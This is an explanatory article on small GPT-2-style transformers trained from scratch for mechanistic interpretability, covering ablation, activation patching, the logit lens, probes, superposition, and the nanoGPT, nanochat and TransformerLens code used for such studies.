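# Small GPT-style transformers trained from scratch as a testbed for mechanistic interpretability

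## What a GPT-2-style model is and why researchers train small ones

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like its successors, it is a decoder-only transformer, a neural network that takes in text split into pieces called tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The prediction at each position uses only the token at that position and the ones before it.

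Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to find out how such a network produces its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled program into source code that a person can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) judges success by whether someone who understands the mechanism can predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or use that knowledge to control or improve it.

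Much of this research uses published models. Other researchers train a small GPT-2-style model themselves, starting from random weights, on a task or text they control, and then analyze its internals. Free software makes this easier, especially nanoGPT, a short program for training such models, and TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing the values inside them.

### One prompt through the model

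Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. One of their prompts looks like this:

`C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E|A>F`

The five rules before the bar are that C implies D, A implies B, and so on. The question after the bar is whether A leads to F. It does, so the model has to write out the chain in order, followed by a 1 for yes: `A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F-1`.

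Maltoni and Ferrara's model is a GPT-2 cut down to two layers, with one attention head per layer and 144,384 parameters in total. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and the largest GPT-2 has about 1.56 billion parameters. Even smaller models exist. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes Brendan Bycroft's interactive 3D diagram of a model with around 85,000 parameters that sorts six letters alphabetically.

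Every character in the prompt is one token, and the vocabulary has 28 of them. (GPT-2's has 50,257, mostly English words and parts of words.) With a marker that opens the answer, the prompt comes to 24 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers by looking it up in a learned table, the token embedding. A second learned table holds one vector for each position, and the model adds the two:

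starting vector = token embedding + position embedding

The letter C occurs at position 1 as the premise of C>D and at position 11 as the conclusion of B>C. Its token vector is the same both times, so only the position vector distinguishes the two occurrences.

The sum is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its length, here 128, is the model's width. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update in each layer as a plain addition:

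new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Most analysis of these models depends on this, because researchers can split the sum into its terms.

Attention moves information from one position to another. At every position an attention head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at an earlier one gives a score for that pair, and the scores become weights:

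A = softmax(mask(QKᵀ / √d_head))

Q and K hold the queries and keys for all positions, and d_head is the number of dimensions the head works in, which is all 128 in the one-head model and often 64 in larger ones. Dividing by the square root of d_head keeps the scores in a similar range for heads of different widths. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights of the unmasked positions are positive and add up to one. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and a masked position gets a weight of exactly zero. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream.

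Suppose the model has written `A>` and the next token should be B. The rule that gives the B is near the start of the prompt, and only attention can carry it to the end of the text. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. They also show that the heads within a layer work independently and add their results to the residual stream.

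The MLP, the other half of a standard layer, never looks across positions. It multiplies the stream at one position up to a larger vector, typically four times the width, passes each number through a nonlinear function (GELU, in GPT-2) and multiplies the result back down:

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues also left out MLPs, and said this was partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

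LayerNorm comes before each of these blocks and once more before the output. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This helps keep training stable, but as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* explains, it complicates analysis by adding a nonlinearity and making the components interdependent. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so the contributions of different heads no longer add up as neatly.

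Finally, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for each of the 28 tokens. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Maltoni and Ferrara always take the most probable token, append it to the text and run the model again. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on language models, found that newcomers often miss that the model predicts the next token at every position, not only the last. Training compares each of these predictions with the token that actually came next.

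The model has only 144,384 parameters to inspect. Each of its two heads has four matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, which together make up 131,072 of those parameters, or about nine tenths.

### The tools for taking it apart

The simplest experiment is ablation, which means removing part of the model and seeing what gets worse. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it on GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Replacing an attention head's output with zeros gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. So they replaced the output with its average over sentences with the same template but unrelated names. If a head outputs a name, averaging removes the information about which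 name it was but preserves the fact that it was a name.

Ablation can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, other heads that don't normally copy it took over. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the removed part.

Activation patching is more selective than deleting an activation, because it replaces the activation with its value from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by its saved value. They compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", then repeat the process for the next activation. Both prompts are English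 sentences about the location of a landmark, so the comparison filters out the parts of the model that handle English or sentence structure and leaves those that have to do with which landmark it is. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, patching in a single vector, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, was enough to make the Colosseum prompt end in "Paris".

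Patching an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that needs two inputs at once. Restoring only one input doesn't restore the output, so the first experiment identifies neither, but breaking either one ruins the output, so the second identifies both. If either input were enough on its own, the first experiment would identify both and the second would identify neither.

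Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions between places. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much is missed in an idealised case where the places connect through linear maps plus a constant. If the output may be any cubic polynomial of the patched activations, single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the space of such polynomials with two places, and 71.4% with five. These percentages match the share of a cubic's terms that contain more than one variable, which is 3 of 10 for two variables and 40 of 56 for five.

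The logit lens reads a model's intermediate predictions without changing its computation. It applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) with examples from GPT-2. For a text that breaks off at "GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" at the early layers and the correct "oregressive" at the later ones.

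The logit lens is more reliable in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that it yields nothing interpretable before layer 21 in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Even a sensible reading may not match the vector's effect on the model's answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third in the vector that switched the answer to "Paris". Maltoni and Ferrara consider the lens effective in their model because the model uses the same table for input and output, and because it has only two layers, so every intermediate state is close to both the input and the output.

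A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Suppose someone collects residual-stream vectors from thousands of the rule prompts, labels each letter as a premise or a conclusion, and fits a linear probe to the labels. The probe would very probably succeed even on the stream before layer 1, because premises and conclusions always occupy the same positions and the stream already includes the position embedding. That success wouldn't show that any later layer uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues raise this objection to probes in general, arguing that they detect correlations and that showing a cause requires an intervention.

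### Circuits and superposition

Researchers hope to use these tools to find a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. For the Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. To test it, they ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how well the circuit performed on its own. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it matches the full model's performance. The full GPT-2 small model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the mean difference between the two logits is 3.56.

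Faithfulness alone is a weak test because the entire model would pass it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether their circuit included everything the model uses for the task and nothing irrelevant to it. The circuit did better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests.

The search is harder because a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this is a name", often doesn't have a dimension or a neuron to itself. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this with five features and two dimensions. When all the features are active all the time, the model gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the model stores all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring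 directions are then 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at nearly a third of its strength, which is called interference. The errors stay tolerable because features this rare are seldom active at the same time as their neighbours.

Small tasks reduce the need for tokens to share dimensions. A model with 128 dimensions has more than enough for a vocabulary of 28 tokens, whereas the largest GPT-2 has to represent 50,257 tokens in 1,600 dimensions.

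### Pretrained models and models from scratch

Maltoni and Ferrara sort research on deductive reasoning in language models into two categories, which also apply to research on other subjects. In the first, researchers analyse medium-sized models already pretrained on broad text. These models often solve only 70 to 80% of the test problems, even though the problems are kept easy, usually one or two rules, to make the analysis manageable. The result is a high-level account of which parts of the model handle which phase of the reasoning, and researchers often cannot rule out that the model is using a sophisticated statistical shortcut that only resembles logic. In the second category, researchers train small models from scratch on the task itself. Accuracy is then close to perfect, the reasoning chains can be longer (up to 15 steps in one study of a six-layer model), and researchers can analyse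 single attention links.

Much of the advantage comes from knowing the data. A researcher who writes the program that generates the examples knows everything the model has seen, and usually knows at least one correct algorithm to compare it with. Maltoni and Ferrara's generator can produce about 469 billion different problems. Their model trained on 3,072 and still solved all 1,024 validation problems, which rules out memorisation. Near-perfect accuracy also helps because it means there is a complete solution to look for. When a model fails a quarter of the time, it is hard to tell whether a proposed mechanism is wrong or the model applies it badly.

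Researchers who train a model themselves can also study how it learned. Accuracy on the rule task started near zero, jumped to about 20% at epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and to 60% at epoch 50, and reached 100% by about epoch 65. Maltoni and Ferrara had saved copies of the model at both jumps, so they could check which parts of the mechanism already worked at each. They could also repeat the training with other random initial weights and other training sets. Only about 20% of the runs with the two-layer model converged within 250 epochs, compared with 80% for a larger version. The mechanism was largely the same in the converged models they examined, but this doesn't show what the unsuccessful ones had learned.

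The two-layer model is also much smaller than GPT-2 small, with two attention heads instead of 144, and it is trained on a single task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trains minimal models only on a symbolic version of the kind of name problem that Wang and colleagues studied. It argues that circuits in broadly pretrained models may be more complex than a task requires, because the same weights have to serve many tasks.

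Sharkey and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing a laboratory animal and ask what the field's equivalent of the fruit fly should be. Ideally, it would be open and cheap to use, with a repeatable training process, public data and several copies trained from different random seeds. A small model trained from scratch easily meets these criteria. They also want the model to be representative of a broad range of systems, which is harder for a small model to achieve.

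Maltoni and Ferrara acknowledge that showing that a small transformer can solve a logical problem in a certain way does not imply that large language models solve it that way. Some of their methods may not carry over either, because they benefit from the shallow model, the shared embedding table and the rigid syntax of the prompts. Sharkey and colleagues worry that if the field concentrates on toy models, it could reward methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

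How serious the objection is depends on universality. Rai and colleagues, like others in the field, use this term for the extent to which different models form similar features and circuits. Findings from toy models transfer to unexamined models if universality holds, but otherwise every model needs its own investigation. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* distinguishes a modest version, that models of similar architecture trained on similar tasks and data are likely to converge on the same solution, from a bold one, that there is a finite family of important circuits reflecting deep principles of how networks learn. Nanda considers the bold version probably false. Even the modest version offers limited support for generalizing from a two-layer model of letter rules to a large model of internet text, because the two share neither data nor task.

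## nanoGPT: a short program for training GPT models

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released nanoGPT at the end of 2022. It is a rewrite of minGPT, his 2020 teaching project with small demonstrations, such as a GPT trained from scratch to add numbers. In the README, he writes that nanoGPT "prioritizes teeth over education". He designed it to train real models quickly, but the code is still short enough to read in one sitting. According to a guide to the repository, also titled *nanoGPT*, the file that defines the model has about 330 lines and the file that trains it about 336.

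A researcher configures the model with a few settings. The defaults match GPT-2 small: 12 layers, 12 heads, a width of 768 and a context length (the longest text the model can read at once) of 1,024 tokens. Dropout is the share of activations that the program sets to zero at random during training, which discourages memorisation. The bias setting decides whether the matrix multiplications and LayerNorms also add learned constants. GPT-2 has these constants, but according to a comment in the model file, *nanogpt / model.py*, leaving them out is "a bit better and faster".

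nanoGPT's default vocabulary has 50,304 entries instead of GPT-2's 50,257. Karpathy found that rounding up to a multiple of 64 made training about 25% faster. His remark was reposted by the developer Simon Willison in February 2023. The 47 extra entries don't correspond to any text, so anyone studying the model's output matrix can ignore them.

### The model file

After a short LayerNorm class, the file defines attention. Each head needs its own query, key and value matrices, but nanoGPT stores those of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into one of 2,304. The code splits the result into queries, keys and values of 768 numbers each, then splits each of those into 12 pieces of 64, one per head. The arithmetic is the same as with 36 separate matrices, but a GPU does it faster in one step.

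nanoGPT is written in the PyTorch library. With PyTorch 2.0 or later, it calls a fast built-in attention routine that also applies the causal mask, which hides later positions. With older versions, it computes attention step by step, using a triangular table of ones as the mask. In both cases, it then places the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a single output matrix.

The MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, as in GPT-2. nanoGPT uses PyTorch's exact GELU, while minGPT's *model.py* uses OpenAI's approximate formula. The results are very close, but someone who moves weights between programs and compares outputs digit by digit will notice the difference.

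Each layer then combines the two parts:

x ← x + attention(LayerNorm₁(x))
x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm₂(x))

LayerNorm acts only on the copy of x that each part reads, so x itself remains a plain sum up to the final LayerNorm. Most weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, but for the two matrices per layer that write to the stream, the code divides this by √(2 × layers) to account for the number of additions. With 12 layers there are 24 additions, so the standard deviation is about 0.004.

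nanoGPT's model reuses its token embedding table as the output matrix, whereas minGPT learns a separate one. Sharing the table reduces GPT-2 small's parameter count by about 38.6 million. nanoGPT's model class can load OpenAI's four published GPT-2 models, so analysis code written for a small nanoGPT model will also run on GPT-2.

### The two standard runs

The README's first example trains a model on a 1 MB text file of Shakespeare, treating each character as a token. The model has 6 layers, 6 heads, a width of 384 and a context of 256 characters. On one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, training takes about three minutes and reaches a validation loss of 1.4697. The loss is the average of −ln p on text held out from training, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next character. A loss of 1.4697 corresponds to a typical p of about 0.23. Spreading the probability evenly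 over the 65 distinct characters in the file would give a loss of 4.17.

The samples have speakers' names, line breaks and text such as "And cowards it be strawn to my bed". A smaller version with 4 layers, 4 heads and a width of 128 trains in about three minutes on a laptop without a GPU and reaches a loss of 1.88.

In *MiniGPT*, Joseph (2026) independently rebuilt the larger model and got almost the same result, a validation loss of 1.4780 after 1,750 steps. By step 5,000, the training loss had fallen to 0.6105 but the validation loss had risen to 1.7055, because the model was increasingly memorising the training text. Researchers who study "the Shakespeare model" at different steps may therefore find quite different mechanisms. nanoGPT's training script also overwrites each saved copy of the model with the next, so researchers have to edit it if they want to follow a mechanism as it develops.

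The second standard run reproduces GPT-2 small. It takes about four days on eight A100s, or 768 GPU-hours, roughly 15,000 times as much as the Shakespeare run. The training text is OpenWebText, an open imitation of the dataset that OpenAI used but never released. The loss falls to about 2.85, while OpenAI's own GPT-2 small scores about 3.11 on the same text. The comparison favors nanoGPT because OpenAI's model was trained on a somewhat different dataset. After a little further training on OpenWebText, OpenAI's model also reaches about 2.85, and Karpathy treats the two as a match.

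Researchers who train models to study how they work internally usually choose sizes near the small end of this range. For example, the main model in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how transformers learn arithmetic, has the same dimensions as the Shakespeare model.

The data loading needs some changes for a task made of separate problems, because the training file cuts windows from one long stream at random places and a window can therefore begin in the middle of a problem. Researchers often want to train on the answers alone, and the model file already supports this by skipping any position whose target is −1 when it computes the loss.

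### Counting the parameters

Nearly all the weights in a layer are in its matrices, and the size of each depends only on the width d:

- query, key and value matrices: 3d²
- attention output matrix: d²
- MLP, from d to 4d and back: 4d² + 4d² = 8d²

Each layer has 12d² weights, where d is the embedding width, so the whole stack has 12 × layers × d², the formula also given in *parameter and flop count in transformer model* (2024). The number of heads doesn't change this count, because adding heads only divides the same matrices into smaller parts. The MLPs contain two thirds of the weights, so a model without them has 4 × layers × d².

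Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a nanoGPT with 6 layers, 8 heads and a width of 64 to add and multiply binary numbers. They report a total of 298K parameters. The formula gives 12 × 6 × 64² = 294,912. A vocabulary of 5 tokens adds 320, 29 positions add 1,856, and the 13 LayerNorms add 832, for a total of 297,920. Biases would have raised the total to about 302K, so the model evidently had none.

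For GPT-2 small, the formula gives 12 × 12 × 768² = 84,934,656. The token embeddings add 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376, and the position embeddings add 1,024 × 768 = 786,432. With 19,200 LayerNorm weights, the total is 124,337,664, which matches the figure in nanoGPT's notebook, *transformer sizing.ipynb*. The *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, gives 124,439,808 because it includes the biases.

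| Model | Layers | Width | 12 × layers × width² | Total without biases | Share in the layers' matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary arithmetic | 6 | 64 | 294,912 | 297,920 | 99% |
| Shakespeare, laptop | 4 | 128 | 786,432 | 804,096 | 98% |
| Shakespeare, GPU | 6 | 384 | 10,616,832 | 10,745,088 | 99% |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 84,934,656 | 124,337,664 | 68% |

The formula is therefore a good estimate of the whole model only when the vocabulary is small. In GPT-2 small, nearly a third of the parameters are in the token table. Published totals can also differ because of counting conventions. When nanoGPT builds a model, it prints a parameter count that leaves out the position embeddings, so it would print 296K for the arithmetic model.

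### Getting at the activations

Karpathy wrote nanoGPT to train models and generate text, and it discards most of what an interpretability researcher wants. The model returns only its logits and, if given targets, the loss. Each layer's output overwrites the previous layer's residual stream. Without targets, the code saves time by computing logits for the last position only, so a researcher who wants predictions at every position has to pass in targets or change that code.

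The attention pattern, the table of weights that shows which positions each head reads from, is harder to get. PyTorch's fast routine returns the averaged values and never hands over the weights. Two changes to the attention class solve this:

```python
# in __init__, in place of the line that checks for the fast routine
self.flash = False

# in forward, straight after the softmax
self.pattern = att.detach()   # batch, head, reading position, position read
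```

The first change has to go in the constructor, because the code builds its triangular mask only if the fast routine is off at that point. PyTorch saves this mask along with the model's weights. A model trained with the fast routine has no mask in its file, so loading it into the edited class fails unless the researcher sets PyTorch to allow missing entries. The model's weights are the same in both versions, so a researcher can train with the fast routine and analyse with the slow one. The slow routine needs more memory for long texts, because each head stores a table of about a million attention weights for 1,024 tokens, compared with 576 for a 24-token prompt.

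The heads' matrices need no retraining to separate, only careful slicing. For head number h, counting from zero:

```python
d, s = attn.n_embd, attn.n_embd // attn.n_head
W_q, W_k, W_v = attn.c_attn.weight.split(d, dim=0)
part = slice(h * s, (h + 1) * s)
q_h, k_h, v_h = W_q[part], W_k[part], W_v[part]
o_h = attn.c_proj.weight[:, part]
```

In the arithmetic model, with 8 heads of 8 dimensions, the large matrix has 192 rows. Head 3 uses rows 24 to 31 for its queries, 88 to 95 for its keys and 152 to 159 for its values, and its output is multiplied by columns 24 to 31 of the output matrix. To ablate this head, a researcher sets entries 24 to 31 of the combined head outputs to zero before the code multiplies them by the output matrix.

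Recording the residual stream takes one added line in the loop over layers, which stores x on each iteration. Edits like this are manageable for one experiment but become tedious when each new question requires another edit. PyTorch's hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model runs, make some of these edits unnecessary. TransformerLens provides hooks for nearly every intermediate value.

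### From nanoGPT to nanochat

In November 2025 Karpathy added a note to the README calling nanoGPT "very old and deprecated" and directing users to its successor, nanochat. The older code remains online, and its age matters less for interpretability than for other uses because much of the published work on circuits describes the GPT-2 design it implements.

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) covers everything needed to build a small chatbot, including the tokenizer, fine-tuning on conversations and a web page for chatting with it, while nanoGPT covers only pretraining on raw text. In nanochat, the user chooses the depth, and the width and number of heads are set from it. The width is 64 times the depth, with one head for every 128 dimensions, so a two-layer model has a width of 128 and a single head. A two-layer model with four heads requires overriding this rule.

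It is also much cheaper to run. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a model that outperformed the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on eight H100 GPUs, at a cost of $73. By March 2026 the time was down to about two hours and the cost to $48, compared with roughly $43,000 for OpenAI in 2019. These costs aren't directly comparable with that of nanoGPT's four-day run, whose target was the loss of the smallest GPT-2.

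Much of the saving comes from better hardware and data, but some comes from changes to the transformer itself:

| Part | nanoGPT | nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| Position | a learned vector added to the token embedding | a rotation of queries and keys by an angle that depends on position |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm with learned weights | RMSNorm, which only rescales and learns nothing; also applied to queries and keys |
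| MLP nonlinearity | GELU | ReLU squared |
| Input and output tables | shared | separate |
| Residual stream | a plain sum | rescaled at each layer, with some of the original embedding mixed back in |
| Attention values | computed from the residual stream | in alternate layers, also looked up directly from the token |
| Logits | one matrix multiplication | the same, then squeezed into the range −15 to 15 |

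Several of these differences affect the analysis directly. nanochat adds no position vector, so the two Cs in the rule prompt of the previous section would start out identical, and a position probe that works on the first residual stream of a nanoGPT model would find nothing in nanochat's. The squeezed logits are no longer a sum of contributions from the heads and MLPs. A raw logit of 15 becomes about 11.4, and each contribution has less effect on the final logit when the others are larger. Because of the looked-up values, what a head copies no longer depends on the residual stream alone. These values are also a large part of the model, with about 604 million parameters in the 24-layer version that the model card *nanochat d24* describes.

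A later addition could change which circuits form. According to the codebase guide *Nanochat*, a "smear gate" mixes the previous token's embedding into the current position before attention. In a GPT-2-style model, only an attention head can bring that information over, and the usual circuit for continuing a repeated phrase needs one head to do so before a second can use it. A nanochat model may not need the first head, because the smear gate already provides the previous token's information. The absence of that head would therefore be weak evidence on whether GPT-2's circuits are universal.

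Losses from nanoGPT and nanochat can't be compared directly, because nanoGPT measures loss per token, while nanochat reports bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits words. Dividing the loss per token by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token converts it to bits per byte. The Shakespeare model, with one byte per character, has a loss of 2.12 bits per byte. The January 2026 nanochat model has a loss of about 0.75, but on entirely different text.

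One user replying to Karpathy's post complained that the design becomes more awkward as a base for experiments the further it moves from the standard transformer. The user could switch off the looked-up values with a one-line change, but then had to guess which training settings Karpathy had tuned with them on. nanoGPT, though deprecated, is still the easier place to start for a study that aims to compare its circuits with those in GPT-2.

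## TransformerLens: reading and changing a model's activations

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He had found plenty of good free software for using and training language models, but very little for looking inside them. Anthropic had an internal tool for this, Garcon, and Nanda modelled his library's core features on it. He wanted researchers to get from an idea for an experiment to its result as quickly as possible.

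The library's original class, HookedTransformer, is a GPT-style transformer with its own settings, and the library contains none of Karpathy's code. HookedTransformer stores the weights in a form that suits analysis. In GPT-2 small, for example, the query weights of a layer are a 12 × 768 × 64 array, with one 768 × 64 matrix per head, so a researcher can select a head by its number instead of slicing a fused matrix.

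### Hooks and the cache

Nearly every intermediate value in the model has a hook point, a named place where a researcher can attach a function. For instance, `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is the table of attention weights in the first layer, and `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream that enters that layer. During a run, the function receives the current value, and whatever it returns replaces that value in the rest of the computation. If the function returns nothing and edits nothing, it only observes. Hook points give access to values inside a layer, whereas PyTorch's own hooks can change only a layer's inputs and outputs.

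`run_with_cache` runs the model once and stores every activation under its name. This can fill memory when the text is long or the model is large, so the researcher can list the activations to keep and stop the run after a given layer.

The library's main tutorial, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, uses a hook to ablate one of the 12 heads in GPT-2 small's first layer, setting the head's values to zero while the model reads a 33-token sentence. (The code removes head 8, although the text beside it says head 7.) The loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls to less than a quarter of what it was. This is only a first indication of the effect's size, because the test uses a single sentence and Wang and colleagues found that ablating with zeros gives noisy results.

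The tutorial's second experiment is activation patching on a pair of sentences. In the clean one, John and Mary have gone to the store and the text breaks off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". The corrupted one has "John gave" in place of "Mary gave", so the answer becomes "Mary". The logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" is 4.276 on the clean sentence and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The program then runs the corrupted sentence again and again, each time replacing the residual stream at one layer and one position with its value from the clean run. It scores each replacement as

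(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. A patch that brought the difference up to 0.769 would score 0.5. With 12 layers and 17 positions, counting a marker at the start, this takes 204 runs, but the code is only a short double loop. In the early layers, only the position of the second "Mary" matters, which is unsurprising because it is the only word that differs. The information stays there until heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) move it to the last position.

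Hooks can cause errors because an attached function stays on the model until something removes it. `run_with_hooks` removes its functions at the end of the run, but if one of them crashes, they stay attached and silently alter the next experiment. Calling `reset_hooks` clears them.

### A session on a small model

*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a tutorial for an AI safety course, trains a model on a task small enough to follow in full. The input is eight digits from 0 to 3. The model must write them in reverse order, adding 1 to each and turning 4 into 0, so 0 1 2 3 2 0 3 1 becomes 2 0 1 3 0 3 2 1. Each example has 17 tokens, including a start marker. The model has one layer, one head, a width of 4 and 365 parameters in total.

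The code below builds this model, trains it, reads its attention pattern and removes its head. The researcher supplies `batches` and `test`, which hold the examples as token numbers.

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer, HookedTransformerConfig

cfg = HookedTransformerConfig(
    n_layers=1, n_heads=1, d_model=4, d_head=4, d_mlp=16,
    d_vocab=5, n_ctx=17, act_fn="relu", normalization_type="LN")
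model = HookedTransformer(cfg)            # starts from random weights

def answer_loss(logits, tokens):          # counts only the eight answer digits
    return model.loss_fn(logits, tokens, per_token=True)[:, 8:].mean()

optimizer = torch.optim.Adam(model.parameters(), lr=0.01)
for tokens in batches:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    answer_loss(model(tokens), tokens).backward()
    optimizer.step()

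torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(test)
pattern = cache["pattern", 0]   # example, head, reading position, position read

def remove_head(z, hook):       # z: example, position, head, dimension
    z[:, :, 0, :] = 0
    return z

ablated = model.run_with_hooks(
    test, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
print(answer_loss(ablated, test) - answer_loss(logits, test))
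```

The activation z is the head's weighted average of values, before the output matrix is applied. The last line prints how much the loss rises without the head. To replace the head's output with its average over the examples rather than with zero, the researcher changes the line inside `remove_head` to `z[:, :, 0, :] = z[:, :, 0, :].mean(dim=0)`.

The tutorial's model reached 100% accuracy on held-out sequences after 30 epochs. Its attention pattern looks like the reversal, with 95% of attention on the last input digit when the model writes the first answer digit. But in the one example whose weights the tutorial prints, the pattern doesn't hold at the fifth answer digit, where attention to all eight input digits adds up to only about 0.002. The rest must have gone to the start marker or to earlier answer digits, which the printed table omits. Checking that each row adds up to one is a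 quick way to catch missing columns.

The tutorial also zeroes the output weights of each part in turn. Accuracy falls to 17.67% without the MLP and 29.19% without attention, so this trained model needs both. These figures don't reliably show which part matters more, because the held-out set isn't representative of all the sequences. The first held-out sequence, 3 2 2 2 1 2 0 0, is number 60,000 when all the sequences are listed in order, so the program evidently split them without shuffling. Every held-out input therefore begins with a 3 followed by a 2 or a 3, and a program that always answered 0 would get 42% of the digits right.

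The ablation also does not establish the tutorial's claim that the task requires an MLP. Adding 1 in this way means applying four fixed replacements. A head's value and output matrices can make these replacements while copying, if the model is wide enough to give the digits independent vectors. Training a second model without MLPs, by setting `attn_only=True` in the configuration, would test the claim directly.

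### Carrying over a nanoGPT model

A researcher who has trained a model with nanoGPT can copy its weights into a HookedTransformer with the same dimensions. TransformerLens has a converter in its `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.nanogpt` module, but anyone who has edited nanoGPT's model file will need to know the conversion steps.

PyTorch stores the matrix of a linear layer with one row per output, while TransformerLens uses one row per input, so most matrices have to be transposed. The attention matrices also have to be split by head. With `sd` as nanoGPT's saved weights and `d` as the width, the conversion of layer `l` is:

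```python
old, new = f"transformer.h.{l}.", f"blocks.{l}."
fused = sd[old + "attn.c_attn.weight"]               # 3d rows, d columns
for name, W in zip("QKV", fused.split(d, dim=0)):
    out[new + f"attn.W_{name}"] = (
        W.T.reshape(d, n_heads, d_head).permute(1, 0, 2))
out[new + "attn.W_O"] = (
    sd[old + "attn.c_proj.weight"].T.reshape(n_heads, d_head, d))
out[new + "mlp.W_in"] = sd[old + "mlp.c_fc.weight"].T
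out[new + "mlp.W_out"] = sd[old + "mlp.c_proj.weight"].T
```

In Maltoni and Ferrara's arithmetic model, the fused matrix of 192 × 64 numbers becomes three matrices of 64 × 64, and then three tables of 8 heads × 64 × 8. The token and position tables keep their shape. nanoGPT also uses the token table for the output, so that table has to be copied twice, the second time transposed. LayerNorm's weights carry over directly, and any biases that nanoGPT did not learn become zeros. The configuration should specify the exact GELU (`"gelu"`), not OpenAI's approximation (`"gelu_new"`). If PyTorch's compiler was on during training, every name in the saved file begins with `_orig_mod.`, a prefix that must be removed before the weights are copied.

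A forgotten transpose is easy to miss. The query matrix of the Shakespeare model is 384 by 384, so it fits either way round, and the program computes nonsense without raising an error. Comparing both models' logits at every position on the same tokens tests for this error. nanoGPT has to run with targets to return logits at every position, and in evaluation mode to turn off dropout.

Small differences are normal because the fast and step-by-step attention routines add numbers in a different order. The resulting drift is about 0.001 for 32-bit numbers, according to a comment in the TransformerLens source code. Switching off nanoGPT's fast routine gives a closer match. The comparison should also come before any of the weight processing described next, because one step of that processing shifts the logits.

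### Simplifying the weights

A trained model's weights include details that make them harder to read but have no effect on its predictions. TransformerLens can rewrite the weights to remove these. TransformerLens' *Further comments*, the project's notes on the algebra, divides LayerNorm into four steps:

x₁ = x₀ − mean(x₀)
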